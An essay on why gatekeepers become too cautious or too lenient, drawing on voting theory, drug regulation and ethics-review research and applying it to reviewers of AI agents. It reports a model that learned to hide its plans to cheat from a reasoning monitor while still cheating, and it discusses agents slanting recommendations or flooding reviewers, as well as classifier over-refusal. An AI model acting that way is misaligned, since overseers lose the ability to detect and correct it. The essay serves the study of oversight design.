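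Approval prompts differ from the budget example because the reviewer can usually say only yes or no. *Accept or Reject* examines such decisions. If the principal has no information of her own, listening to the agent's recommendation produces the same outcome as letting the agent decide. The agent recommends its strong cases along with some weak ones, in a mixture just good enough to be worth accepting. For example, a gatekeeper who blocks actions above 1% risk might approve everything an agent recommends because the average risk is 0.9%, even though a few of those actions carry a 5% risk. As the agent's aims move further from the principal's, more bad projects get through. A gatekeeper who relies entirely on the agent's description may therefore delay its actions without improving the outcome.

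These models don't settle how to treat dangerous actions. Losses on a scale from 0 to 1 leave out catastrophes, and the budget example assumes that the principal knows exactly how the agent's aims differ from hers. If one action in a thousand could destroy a company, stopping it may be worth many distorted proposals, but the models do show that the distortion should be weighed against that benefit.

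### How honest people are in experiments

*Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) tested these ideas in a laboratory. A manager and a worker faced three possible projects, and only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three of the situations, both did best with the same project. In the fourth, one project paid the manager 120 and the worker 10, another paid the reverse, and a compromise paid 80 to each. The manager could either decide after hearing the worker's advice or let the worker choose from all or some of the projects.

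Workers almost always told the truth when their interests matched their managers', and distorted their reports when interests conflicted. Their messages were still more informative than the simplest version of the theory predicts. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof think a few trusting managers may explain part of the difference, because workers then gain from keeping their language meaningful. The distortion under conflicting interests suggests that an agent's statements are least reliable for the actions where a gatekeeper most needs the truth.

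Managers who delegated allowed fewer projects as conflict became more likely, as the theory recommends. If conflict arises 40% of the time, a manager facing a self-interested worker can expect 60 if she lets the worker choose freely and 70 if she first removes the project that would hurt her most in a conflict. However, she also loses that project when it would have been best for both of them. The chance of conflict had no clear effect on whether managers delegated at all, and many kept the decision for themselves.

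An earlier experiment, *Authority and communication in the laboratory* (Lai and Lim, 2012), compared two games. In the game where delegating was a bad choice, principals almost always kept control and agents told them the truth. In the game that favoured delegation, many more principals delegated, but Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof note that a good number still kept a decision they should have given away.

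### When everyone has a veto

A unanimity rule gives every member of a group a veto over change. Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005) argue in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* that this discourages open discussion, although the need to persuade everyone might seem to encourage it.

The example is a jury of three. Each juror privately sees one piece of evidence, which points to the truth with probability p. A cautious juror wants to convict only if all three pieces point to guilt, while a severe juror wants to convict if at least one does. Jurors know their own type but not the others'. They tell one another what they saw and then vote, and a single vote to acquit frees the defendant.

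A severe juror whose evidence points to innocence sometimes gains by falsely saying that it points to guilt, and she never loses by it. If the other two jurors both saw evidence of guilt and one of them is cautious, her lie produces the conviction she wants. If they both saw evidence of innocence, she doesn't want a conviction, and she can still vote to acquit after lying.

Majority rule takes away that insurance. If the other jurors are both severe and both saw evidence of innocence, they will believe her lie and convict, and she can't stop them. Let q be the probability that any other juror is cautious. Honesty is then her best choice if:

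((1 − q)/q)² ≥ p(1 − p)/(p³ + (1 − p)³)

If q is 50%, this holds for any evidence that is right more than half the time. If q is 70%, the evidence must be right at least 86% of the time. A cautious juror who saw evidence of guilt faces a similar condition with the two types reversed.

Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove more generally that, under a unanimity rule, complete honesty is possible only if everyone knows that all the members would agree once they had the same evidence. They assume that members agree on which way each piece of evidence points, even if they disagree about how much evidence is enough.

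In this model the veto encourages members to oversell the case for acting, because each of them can still block it later. A manager might likewise praise a project in a meeting, knowing that it can't start without her signature. Disclosing everyone's preferences first doesn't help. If jurors have different standards and know each other's, majority rule doesn't produce complete honesty either. Austen-Smith and Feddersen conclude that requiring people to declare their biases before a debate can discourage them from sharing evidence.

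Their theorem is about complete honesty. A committee may learn a great deal from members who are only partly honest, and the paper leaves open how voting rules compare in that case.

*Deliberative Voting* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2007) criticizes most earlier comparisons of voting rules for leaving out discussion. It shows that once members can talk, a wide range of rules makes the same outcomes possible. This is because everyone can vote for the same option after a discussion, and under majority rule no single member can then change the result by switching. The argument fails under unanimity, where one member can always block. The result describes what a group could achieve under each rule, and a real group may do much worse.

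Goeree and Yariv's 2011 laboratory experiments seriously challenge the idea that requiring unanimity ruins debate. Groups voted under several rules, with and without free discussion. The voting rule mattered much less when people could talk, largely because they tended to share their evidence truthfully even when their preferences differed. But the participants had no careers or reputations at stake, so they may have been more candid than members of a real committee.

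The argument against unanimity also assumes that nobody can check what a juror says. In later theoretical models where jurors can show their evidence, unanimity can perform better than any other rule. A juror with a veto can refuse to agree until she sees proof, which makes it harder for others to hide evidence. A gatekeeper for an AI agent can likewise ask for records that the agent didn't write, such as the result of Claude Code's own check for unsaved work, and block the action if they are missing.

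### Five chances to act and five chances to block

Vetoes can cause trouble even if everyone is honest and wants the same thing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, begin with the reverse problem, in which any member of a group can act alone. If each of N people has an independent probability p of wrongly judging a harmful act to be good, the probability that at least one goes ahead is:

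1 − (1 − p)^N

If five people each err 10% of the time, independently of one another, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The most optimistic person decides for everybody, even though nobody is reckless or selfish.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same mathematics applies whether any one member of a group can take an action or any one member can block it. If five reviewers each independently block 10% of harmless proposals, and one block is enough, 41% of harmless proposals fail. A majority vote would wrongly stop fewer than 1%.

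Separate vetoes also stop more harm. If each reviewer catches half of the harmful proposals, five reviewers with separate vetoes stop 97% of them, while a majority vote stops only 50%. An organisation guarding against a disaster may accept the 41% for that reason, but one reviewing ordinary website changes probably shouldn't. These figures assume that reviewers make errors independently. Five reviewers who read the same misleading summary may all make the same mistake, in which case the extra vetoes stop little additional harm and block few additional good proposals.

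One remedy is for anyone who can act alone to ask what their estimate would mean if it were the most optimistic in the group, and for anyone with a veto to ask what theirs would mean if it were the most pessimistic. Bostrom and colleagues calculate a case with four people whose errors are typically as large as the differences between good and bad initiatives. Each person should act only if the initiative looks better than neutral by at least the size of a typical error. By symmetry, if each person had a veto, they should block the initiative only if it looks at least that much worse than neutral.

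Another remedy is for members to accept the group's decision while continuing to disagree aloud. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought." This approach protects the discussion because a member can make an unpopular argument without anyone fearing that she will act on it.

An obvious objection is that people who defied their group have sometimes been right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably opposed it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an internet forum, cites their concession that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures. They also suggest that past societies may have been too deferential, so that some excess independent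 action brought them closer to the right amount. The historical question remains open, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic for a group whose members are already willing to act.

### When discussion is the risky act

A group can't always settle a disagreement by sharing what it knows, because the disagreement may be about whether to share it. This happened with research on H5N1 bird flu. By 2011, a team in the Netherlands and another in the United States had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human flu. The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

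In December 2011, a board that advises the US government on biosecurity recommended that journals publish two flu papers without the details someone would need to repeat the experiments. Supporters of full publication argued that health agencies needed to know which mutations to look for, and that other scientists had to be able to check the results. Opponents feared the papers would help someone make a weapon or cause an accident. In January 2012, flu researchers announced a pause in this kind of experiment. In March the board reviewed revised versions and changed its advice, and both papers appeared in full later that year.

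By the time the board reviewed the work, the teams had already made the viruses, and editors, reviewers and colleagues knew of the results. One proposed compromise was to publish the conclusions and send the methods only to scientists with a good reason to see them, but no system existed for deciding who qualified. A review before the experiments could have considered the risk of an accident as well as the risk of publication.

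As Bostrom and colleagues recount, a large group of American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to suspend recombinant DNA experiments until they could discuss the dangers together. The pause lasted until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. The scientists could debate freely because the main danger lay in doing the experiments. In the H5N1 dispute, by contrast, a full debate about the methods would have revealed much of what the board wanted to withhold.

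### Penalties for what a model says

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can search that reasoning for signs of bad intent. In 2025, OpenAI researchers tested what happens when training also penalises those signs. Before the penalty, a model that cheated on programming tasks often wrote that it planned to. Under the penalty, it learned to leave the plan out of its reasoning but often still cheated, so the monitor could no longer warn of it.

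OpenAI advised developers against putting strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning, even when it contains things they would rather not see. Developers can hide the raw text from users and show a cleaned-up summary. Researchers from several leading AI companies made a similar appeal later in 2025. Avoiding direct penalties on reasoning remains common advice, but following it is voluntary, and developers can reintroduce the pressure by accident. For example, a developer who repeatedly discards versions of a model that a monitor flags may end up keeping the one that reveals least.

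A monitor can block an action based on the agent's reasoning without teaching the agent to hide that reasoning, provided the developer keeps the verdict out of later training. If the reviewer can't see the reasoning, as with OpenAI's Auto-review, disguising it doesn't help the agent pass review, but choosing its visible messages carefully still can.

### Free discussion with controlled execution

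The usual remedy is to let people and agents propose anything and require approval only before they act. A coding agent could suggest deleting every old branch on the server and explain why, while the harness blocks the command until someone approves it. Claude Code's plans work roughly this way, and rejecting one wastes little because nothing has run yet.

Separating discussion from the verdict helps less than it seems to if the gatekeeper bases its verdict on the discussion. The review board could promise the engineer that she may raise any idea she likes, but if an honest risk estimate of 5% leads to a refusal, she has a reason to say 1%. If the board instead usually asks for a backup and a test run, admitting the risk gets her a safer version of her project. A gatekeeper that can request changes is therefore likely to learn more about the risks than one that can only refuse.

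It may also help if the person who runs the discussion isn't the one who decides. Dessein's *Why a Group Needs a Leader* compares committees that vote with committees in which a leader has the final word. In his model, a leader often makes better decisions because members waste less time arguing for their own benefit. Giving someone else control of the discussion, so that members are guaranteed a right to speak, may improve the results further. The members' interests would still differ, so the leader would still need a way to check what they say.

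Proposals can also take a lot of work to prepare, even when anyone is free to make them. If a proposal takes 10 hours to prepare and would be worth 40 hours if approved, it is worth preparing only when the chance of approval is above 25%. A board that refuses four in five will stop receiving most proposals of this kind, even if it invites them. A firm deciding whether to submit a drug to a regulator makes a similar calculation. Reviewing a one-page outline first would reduce the work lost to a refusal. AI agents, by contrast, can write proposals with almost no effort, so an agent that may submit any number of proposals on any subject can overload its reviewer and cause approval fatigue.

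Finally, some proposals, such as an agent's promise to a seller, have effects before anyone approves them. An agent that asks an outside expert about a client's problem may reveal who the client is. Messages to outsiders therefore need the same review as any other action. Limiting the discussion to a few trusted people reduces the danger but excludes outsiders who might spot a mistake. For most software work the danger is small, and an agent can safely discuss a deletion with its user at any length.

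## Why do gatekeepers become too cautious, or too lenient?

Gatekeepers tend to avoid the mistake they are criticized for more. If people blame a gatekeeper mainly for the harm it lets through, it will block too much, and if they complain mainly about being stopped, it will block too little. Drug regulators, ethics boards and the reviewers of AI agents face these two pressures in different proportions.

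### A gatekeeper's private threshold

Suppose a missed harm is nine times as bad as a wrongful block. It is then best for everyone if the gatekeeper blocks actions whose probability of harm is above 1/(9 + 1), or 10%. But if the gatekeeper takes the full blame for a missed harm and feels only a tenth of the loss from a wrongful block, the harm still counts as 9 for the gatekeeper and the wrongful block as only 0.1. Its own threshold is therefore 0.1/(9 + 0.1), or about 1.1%.

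This gatekeeper blocks every action with a risk of harm between 1.1% and 10%, although all of them should go ahead. If 1,000 actions each carry a 5% risk, blocking them prevents about 50 harms and stops about 950 useful actions. The 50 harms are as bad as 450 wrongful blocks, so the net loss is equivalent to 500 useful actions. But the gatekeeper counts the 950 wrongful blocks as only 95, far fewer than 450, so blocking looks clearly right to it.

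More generally, if the gatekeeper bears a share a of the harm H and a share b of the loss L, it blocks an action when its probability of harm q satisfies:

q > b·L / (a·H + b·L)

| Share of the harm it bears | Share of the loss from wrongful blocks it bears | Its threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | 10% |
| All | A tenth | 1.1% |
| A tenth | All | 53% |
| A tenth | A tenth | 10% |

The two shares affect the threshold only through their ratio, so a gatekeeper who bears a tenth of each has the right threshold but little reason to read carefully. Harsher punishment for missed harms may make the gatekeeper more attentive, but it also lowers the threshold unless wrongful blocks become more unpleasant for them too.

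### Why one mistake is easier to see

*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) describes two cases from drug regulation that show how differently the mistakes come to light. In September 2004 the drug company Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx after a trial found that it doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes. A scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had approved the drug, attributed 27,000 to 55,000 deaths to it in a memorandum the agency published.

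The other case is beta-blockers, heart drugs that reached American patients late. The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that delaying one of them caused more than 10,000 deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting call the estimate plausible, but they note that it wasn't based on a rigorous statistical method and they know of no replication. Even if Wardell was right, nobody could say which patients the drug would have saved.

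Investigators can compare the medical records of patients who took a harmful drug with those of other patients, but they have no such records for a drug kept off the market unless another country approves it. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) places the victims of delay in an "invisible graveyard". An essay on the economics website Econlib makes a similar argument about airport security. If a screener lets an attacker through, investigators can trace the mistake to that screener, but nobody loses a job for delaying 10,000 harmless passengers.

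The imbalance can change, however. The economist Milton Friedman argued in the 1970s that drug regulators worry only about approving bad drugs. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) cites Carpenter's later argument that patients' groups have since made delays much more visible. Patients who know that a drug exists but can't get it can complain, so the FDA now hears complaints about delays as well as about bad drugs.

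### Is the American drug regulator too strict?

The FDA's standards are too strict for some diseases but not others, according to *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019). If fear of blame alone explained the standards, they should be too strict for nearly every disease. The paper examined the statistical test that a drug has to pass in a clinical trial. By convention, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. Allowing a higher chance makes the test more lenient, so it passes more useless drugs but rejects fewer useful ones.

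The researchers calculated the figure that would do patients the least harm overall. For pancreatic cancer, it was between 23.9% and 27.8%, so the usual test was far too strict. For prostate cancer, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the test was too lenient.

*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), an earlier version, shows where the difference comes from. It used American data on deaths and disability to rate the severity of each disease from 0 to 1. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05, while the side effects of a useless drug scored 0.07. For each patient, rejecting a working drug for pancreatic cancer was therefore about ten times as bad as approving a useless one. For prostate cancer, rejecting a working drug was slightly less bad than approving a useless one. The model also counted the harm to patients during the trial and the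 time other patients spent waiting for its result.

The 2015 version covered 25 leading causes of death. The usual test was too strict for 20 of them and too lenient for the other five, including diabetes and breast cancer. Fear of blame doesn't explain why a regulator would be too lenient about diabetes drugs. A simpler explanation is that regulators apply one convention to very different diseases. Montazerhodjat and Lo trace that convention to quality control in manufacturing.

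The size of the gap depends on two disputable assumptions. The model assumes that every drug has the same side effects, although a cancer drug may be much more toxic than a blood-pressure pill. It also assumes that half of the drugs entering these trials work. If only one in ten did, the best figure for pancreatic cancer under the same formula would be about 4% instead of 27.9%, and the usual test would be only slightly too strict. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest using results from earlier trials to make both assumptions more realistic.

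### Does ethics review cost lives?

Before researchers can test a treatment on people, an ethics board usually has to approve the study. In 2011 Simon Whitney and Carl Schneider estimated how many people had died because such rules slowed ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug in people who had just had heart attacks. British doctors could enrol a patient after briefly mentioning the research, while American doctors needed a signature on a 1,750-word form. Britain enrolled about 6,000 patients and the United States about 400.

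Whitney and Schneider estimated that the trial would have ended eight months earlier if the United States had enrolled patients as fast as Britain. Hunter (2015), in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, sets out their calculation:

19,633 patients a month × 5.6% fewer deaths × 8 months × 75% uptake ≈ 6,500 lives

The uptake figure accounts for doctors who did not adopt the treatment. Whitney later made the same argument about a delayed trial on the care of premature babies.

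Hunter, a bioethicist, objects that the delay in ISIS-2 came mostly from asking patients for informed consent. Researchers ought to do that whether or not a board requires it, so the board is not responsible for the time it takes. This is a strong objection to the figure of 6,500, although informed consent may not require a heart-attack patient to read a 1,750-word form.

ISIS-2 was also an unusually successful trial of a treatment for a very common condition. Delaying a treatment that turns out not to work causes no deaths, so the figure is a poor guide to a typical study. Whitney and Schneider acknowledge this.

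Hunter's main objection is that researchers work on other studies while a board decides, so the total amount of research hardly falls. This is convincing for a team with several equally promising projects, but less so when the delayed study is the urgent one, because patients then wait for an important result while the team produces a less important one.

The dispute resumed when Pearce (2026) argued in *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* that delays from ethics review cause far more deaths than they prevent, and that patients with fatal diseases should decide for themselves which risks to take. Part of the evidence is the pancreatic-cancer result, which concerns the FDA's statistical test and has no direct bearing on ethics boards. Min-Fu Tsan replied that Pearce had no data showing that boards delay trials. In *Responses to Commentaries on "Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It"*, Pearce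 cites a scheme that cut the average review time from 63 days to 18.8. This is good evidence that much of the delay was avoidable, but it doesn't show how many deaths the delay caused.

Researchers cause some of the delay themselves. In *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013) followed one study through the boards of 14 institutions. The local researchers took an average of 45 days to submit their applications, and the boards took 14 days to approve them. But Patel and colleagues think unclear rules may explain the slow submissions. If so, the boards' records understate how much time the review system takes.

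Evidence about the benefits of ethics review is also weak and mostly indirect, as Hunter concedes. A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reviewing a later book by Whitney, gives very rough guesses that the stricter system in place since the 1990s prevents fewer than ten deaths a decade and causes tens of thousands. The post attributes the strictness more to pressure from lawyers, regulators, politicians and reporters than to the boards' members. If that is right, replacing the members would change little.

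### Regulators who know they will be judged in hindsight

A gatekeeper who fears criticism may also choose a half-measure. In Malladi's model, a regulator must decide how widely to approve a new product. Everyone eventually learns whether the product was good, and critics then compare her decision with the best one in hindsight. She doesn't know how likely each outcome is, so she tries to limit the worst criticism she could face.

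Suppose a gatekeeper wants to keep the worst criticism she could face as low as possible. Fully approving a product that proves bad would bring 60 units of criticism, and fully refusing one that proves good would bring 40. If those are her only choices, she refuses. If she can approve the product for a share y of the market, she faces criticism of 60y if it proves bad and 40(1 − y) if it proves good. The larger of these is lowest when the two are equal, which happens when y is 0.4 and both are 24. She therefore approves the product for 40% of the market, or delays it for a corresponding time, even though she expects to learn nothing in the meantime.

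A regulator who cared only about a product's average quality, and assigned a probability to each outcome, would nearly always either approve it fully or reject it. In a fuller version of the model, firms can run trials and show her only the favourable results. If critics also blame her for the expense of those trials, she may grant limited approval to a firm that shows no evidence. She may also withhold full approval from a firm whose evidence proves that its product is better than the existing one.

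Malladi notes that the model fits a pattern in FDA decisions, where the agency eventually approved nearly all the drugs that had finished their trials, but after long delays. Reviewers also need time to read an application, so the pattern is weak evidence that they fear criticism. The model also makes the strong assumption that a regulator looks only at the worst case, however unlikely.

Limited approval can be useful if someone measures the results and uses them to decide what to do next. If a manager allows an AI agent on two of a company's five teams, and a year later has neither measured the results nor changed the arrangement, the manager may only be hedging against criticism.

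### Strictness changes what firms submit

A gatekeeper's strictness is hard to judge from its record, because applicants adjust to that strictness. Carpenter and Ting model a firm that knows more than the regulator about its product. The firm can run trials, whose results the regulator sees, and then submit the product or abandon it. Both the firm and the regulator want good products on the market, but the regulator has a higher standard.

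For example, suppose the regulator requires an expected quality of 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. After one successful trial, a strong product has an expected quality of 0.43 and a weak one 0.29, but the regulator sees only the success and can't tell which type it is. If strong and weak products are equally common at the start, and strong ones are twice as likely to succeed in a trial, two-thirds of the products with one success are strong. Their average quality is 0.38, so the regulator approves them all. A third of the products she approves are weak, and she would have refused them if she had known what the firm knew.

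If weak products were more common, approving everything would bring average quality below the regulator's standard. She would have to refuse some submissions, and some firms with weak products would run another trial or give up. In the model, the average quality of approved products often ends up exactly at her minimum. She can discourage the worst products but not the ones just below her standard.

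The model also predicts which firms will get more bad products approved. When a small firm, for which tests are expensive, submits a product after little testing, the regulator suspects that it was avoiding a test it might fail, so she refuses more often. Bad products approved after little testing should therefore come more often from large firms, which can test cheaply. Those approved after a long series of tests should come more often from small firms, because the regulator trusts a small firm more when it has paid for so many tests, which suggests that it believes in its product.

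Carpenter and Ting found support for this reversal in 25 years of FDA approvals, using later safety problems to identify bad approvals. They could not assign firms to long or short testing, so other differences between the drugs may explain some of the result. It still shows why a low number of bad approvals is poor evidence that a regulator reviews carefully, since firms may have held back their bad products. Similarly, an agent may stop proposing actions it has learned its reviewer refuses, and the reviewer's record will then improve even though the reviewer has not changed.

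### When complaints make a gatekeeper lenient

Canice Prendergast's *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (2003) explains the opposite bias, toward leniency. Many organisations check an official's decisions only when a client complains. Clients who are wrongly refused a benefit will complain, but those who wrongly receive one have no reason to, so an official who wants to avoid an investigation may approve too many claims. Prendergast shows that an organisation may respond by ignoring some justified complaints, because otherwise its officials would give in to every client.

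Clare Leaver tested a similar idea in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2009), a study of the commissions that regulate electricity prices in American states. An electricity company protests if a commission sets its prices too low, while households seldom know when a price is too high. Leaver argues that officials who worry about their reputations keep the company quiet by leaving generous prices alone. Commissions whose members served longer terms reviewed prices more often, and households in those states paid less. This fits the theory if officials with secure jobs fear complaints less, though states with longer terms may also differ in other ways.

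Drug regulators tend to be too cautious because injured patients and their families can trace the injury to an approved drug and complain. Regulators of electricity prices tend to be too lenient, since households can't easily trace a high bill to a review that never took place. Whether a gatekeeper for an AI agent becomes strict or lenient probably also depends on who notices its mistakes.

The user of a coding agent notices every interruption. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a user who has approved 200 actions has an 82% chance of never having approved a harmful one. To that user, the prompts look pointless even if they are worthwhile. A user who underestimates the odds of harm tenfold makes the same choices as one who bears only a tenth of the harm, so in the earlier example they would allow actions with up to a 53% risk. Approval fatigue causes more misses, but the user's threshold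 would be too lenient even if they paid full attention.

Companies that sell agents have a commercial reason to reduce wrongful blocks before wrongful approvals. A customer whose work stops can complain or switch to a competitor, but a stranger who receives a leaked file may never learn which agent sent it. A public disaster would still hurt the seller's reputation, so the pressure to be lenient is strongest when the possible harm is small and falls on outsiders.

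Staff who approve AI products can face similar pressure. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in similar jobs about the responsible use of generative AI. Colleagues often see product managers as the gatekeepers who decide whether a product is released. But the managers mostly saw themselves as upholding standards their superiors had set, and many were unsure who was responsible for ethical problems.

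The managers could do some things without the company's support, such as reviewing their own team's work or protecting private data. But delaying a release or commissioning an audit needed time, money and incentives that only the company could provide. Some responsible practices were up to 14 times as likely where leaders were committed to them or the company had clear principles. These results rely on the managers' reports of their own behaviour, and companies with committed leaders may also hire different people. Still, the results suggest that giving someone the power to stop a release achieves little if the company rewards them only for shipping it.

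### Automated reviewers tuned against one error

A developer's choices affect a reviewing model much as career worries affect a human reviewer. If the developer tests the model mainly on harmful requests, the strictest version will get the best score. The result is over-refusal, in which a model turns down harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

In early 2025 Anthropic published tests of classifiers that screen a chatbot's conversations for dangerous information. The first version withstood thousands of hours of attempts to get past it, but it refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic then tuned a new version both to block attacks and to avoid refusing harmless requests, which greatly reduced the unnecessary refusals. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025), a test built from harmless requests that sound dangerous, found a similar tradeoff across many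 language models, with those that refused more harmful requests usually refusing more harmless ones too.

These tests concern what a chatbot will say, but reviewers of actions show the same pattern. Claude Code's auto mode uses a fast filter that errs towards blocking and, on its own, stops many harmless actions. A slower check then allows most of those actions, but it also lets more overeager ones through.

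Training a reviewer to imitate users could make it much more lenient. The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands, so a model trained on their answers would learn to treat such commands as safe.

A developer can avoid much of this by deciding how much weight to give each of the two errors before tuning, then testing on a realistic mix of harmful and harmless actions. But if the weights are set only by the team that handles customers' complaints, or only by the team that answers for security incidents, the automated reviewer will reflect that team's bias.

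### Remedies and their side effects

The most direct remedy for excessive caution is to check a random sample of refusals as well as approvals. In the example at the start of this section, the gatekeeper bore only a tenth of the loss from wrongful blocks. If its employer audited a random tenth of all refusals and counted each wrongful one nine times against the gatekeeper, the penalty would make up roughly the missing nine-tenths. The same method works for leniency if the auditor samples approvals.

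A refusal is hard to audit when nobody knows what the blocked action would have done. An auditor can often run a blocked software command on a copy of the system, but can't do the same with a message to a customer and has to rely on judgment. Large penalties for a few randomly chosen mistakes can also seem unfair to reviewers and may discourage good people from taking the job.

Auditors should also judge a decision by what the reviewer knew at the time. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose that AI companies record who made each important decision, who challenged it beforehand and how the decision-maker answered. If harm follows, a review would examine whether the evidence was disclosed and the warning answered. The paper warns that judging people by outcomes alone leads to behavior like that of a surgeon who refuses the sickest patients to keep his death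 rate low. But a nervous reviewer can fill the written record with warnings about everything, which makes the serious ones harder to find.

Delay is another loss that stays hidden unless someone records it. *Systems approach to assessing and improving local human research Institutional Review Board performance* describes an institution where one ethics committee took a median of 53 days to approve a type of large drug trial, significantly longer than the others, because it was repeating a scientific review that the FDA had already done. After the institution trained the chairs of the slowest committees and showed them their own figures, the difference disappeared. Approval times alone can't show whether the committees' decisions also became better or worse.

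A gatekeeper can also improve its recorded times without working faster, for example by returning applications as incomplete. Hunter reports that applications in the Australian state of New South Wales spent an average of 77 days in review in 2012, 45 with the ethics committees and 32 with the researchers answering them. An institution that counted only the 45 days would reward committees for asking more questions, so it should also record the total time.

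Appeals expose wrongful blocks because the people who were blocked have a reason to report them. But an appeal is also a complaint, and officials who want to avoid complaints may approve too much, as Prendergast's argument predicts. People whom a wrongful approval would harm often don't know about the decision, so they can't appeal. An organisation that lets users contest an AI reviewer's refusals therefore also needs a way for outsiders to report harm from the actions it allowed. It could send appeals to a different reviewer, so that the first has less reason to give in.

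Deadlines limit delay, but their effect depends on what happens when time runs out. A 1938 law gave the FDA 60 days to object to a new drug, after which approval was automatic. A 1962 law extended the period to 180 days and ended automatic approval, so a slow review no longer favoured the firm but favoured caution.

Since the 1990s the FDA has worked to target times for its reviews. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched shortly before the deadlines, and that drugs approved in those last weeks were more likely to have serious safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, a deadline can make an overly cautious reviewer hasty at the end of the review. More reviewers, or an early warning when a case is falling behind, would reduce the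 pressure. Automatically approving an agent's action when a reviewer fails to answer would be riskier, because an attacker could flood the reviewer with requests and wait.

Independent pay and secure jobs protect gatekeepers from pressure in either direction. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the person who challenges a decision to have pay and promotion that don't depend on its going ahead. They compare this protection to Toyota's rule that any worker can stop the production line without being punished. Leaver's results on longer terms also support the idea. Independence makes the two shares in the threshold formula more equal, but it can do so by making both of them small. A reviewer whom nobody can reward or dismiss may have little reason to work quickly or learn from mistakes.

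A government can also let a firm act without approval and make it pay for any harm afterwards. A firm that keeps the benefit of useful actions and pays in full for harmful ones has an incentive to set the right threshold for acting, without a gatekeeper or the delay of review. Pearce proposes a related change for medicine, with less review before patients receive a treatment and much closer monitoring afterwards.

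Liability works badly when the damage is greater than the firm can pay. Suppose a harm is nine times as bad as losing a useful action, but the firm's assets cover only three times the value of that action. The firm will act until the risk of harm reaches 1/(3 + 1), or 25%, although it should stop at 1/(9 + 1), or 10%. Compulsory insurance can cover the rest of the damage, but the insurer will want to inspect the firm's precautions before it sells a policy, which makes the insurer a gatekeeper too.

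Courts can make the opposite mistake and blame a product for harm it didn't cause. The maker of a Lyme disease vaccine withdrew it from the American market in 2002 amid lawsuits and weak sales, although the FDA had found no proof that it caused the alleged injuries. For this reason, American law now protects the makers of many vaccines from such lawsuits. Harm from an AI agent may be even harder to trace, because the user, the company that built the agent and the owner of the affected system can each blame the others. Without a reliable record of what the agent did and who authorised it, the victim may have nobody to sue.
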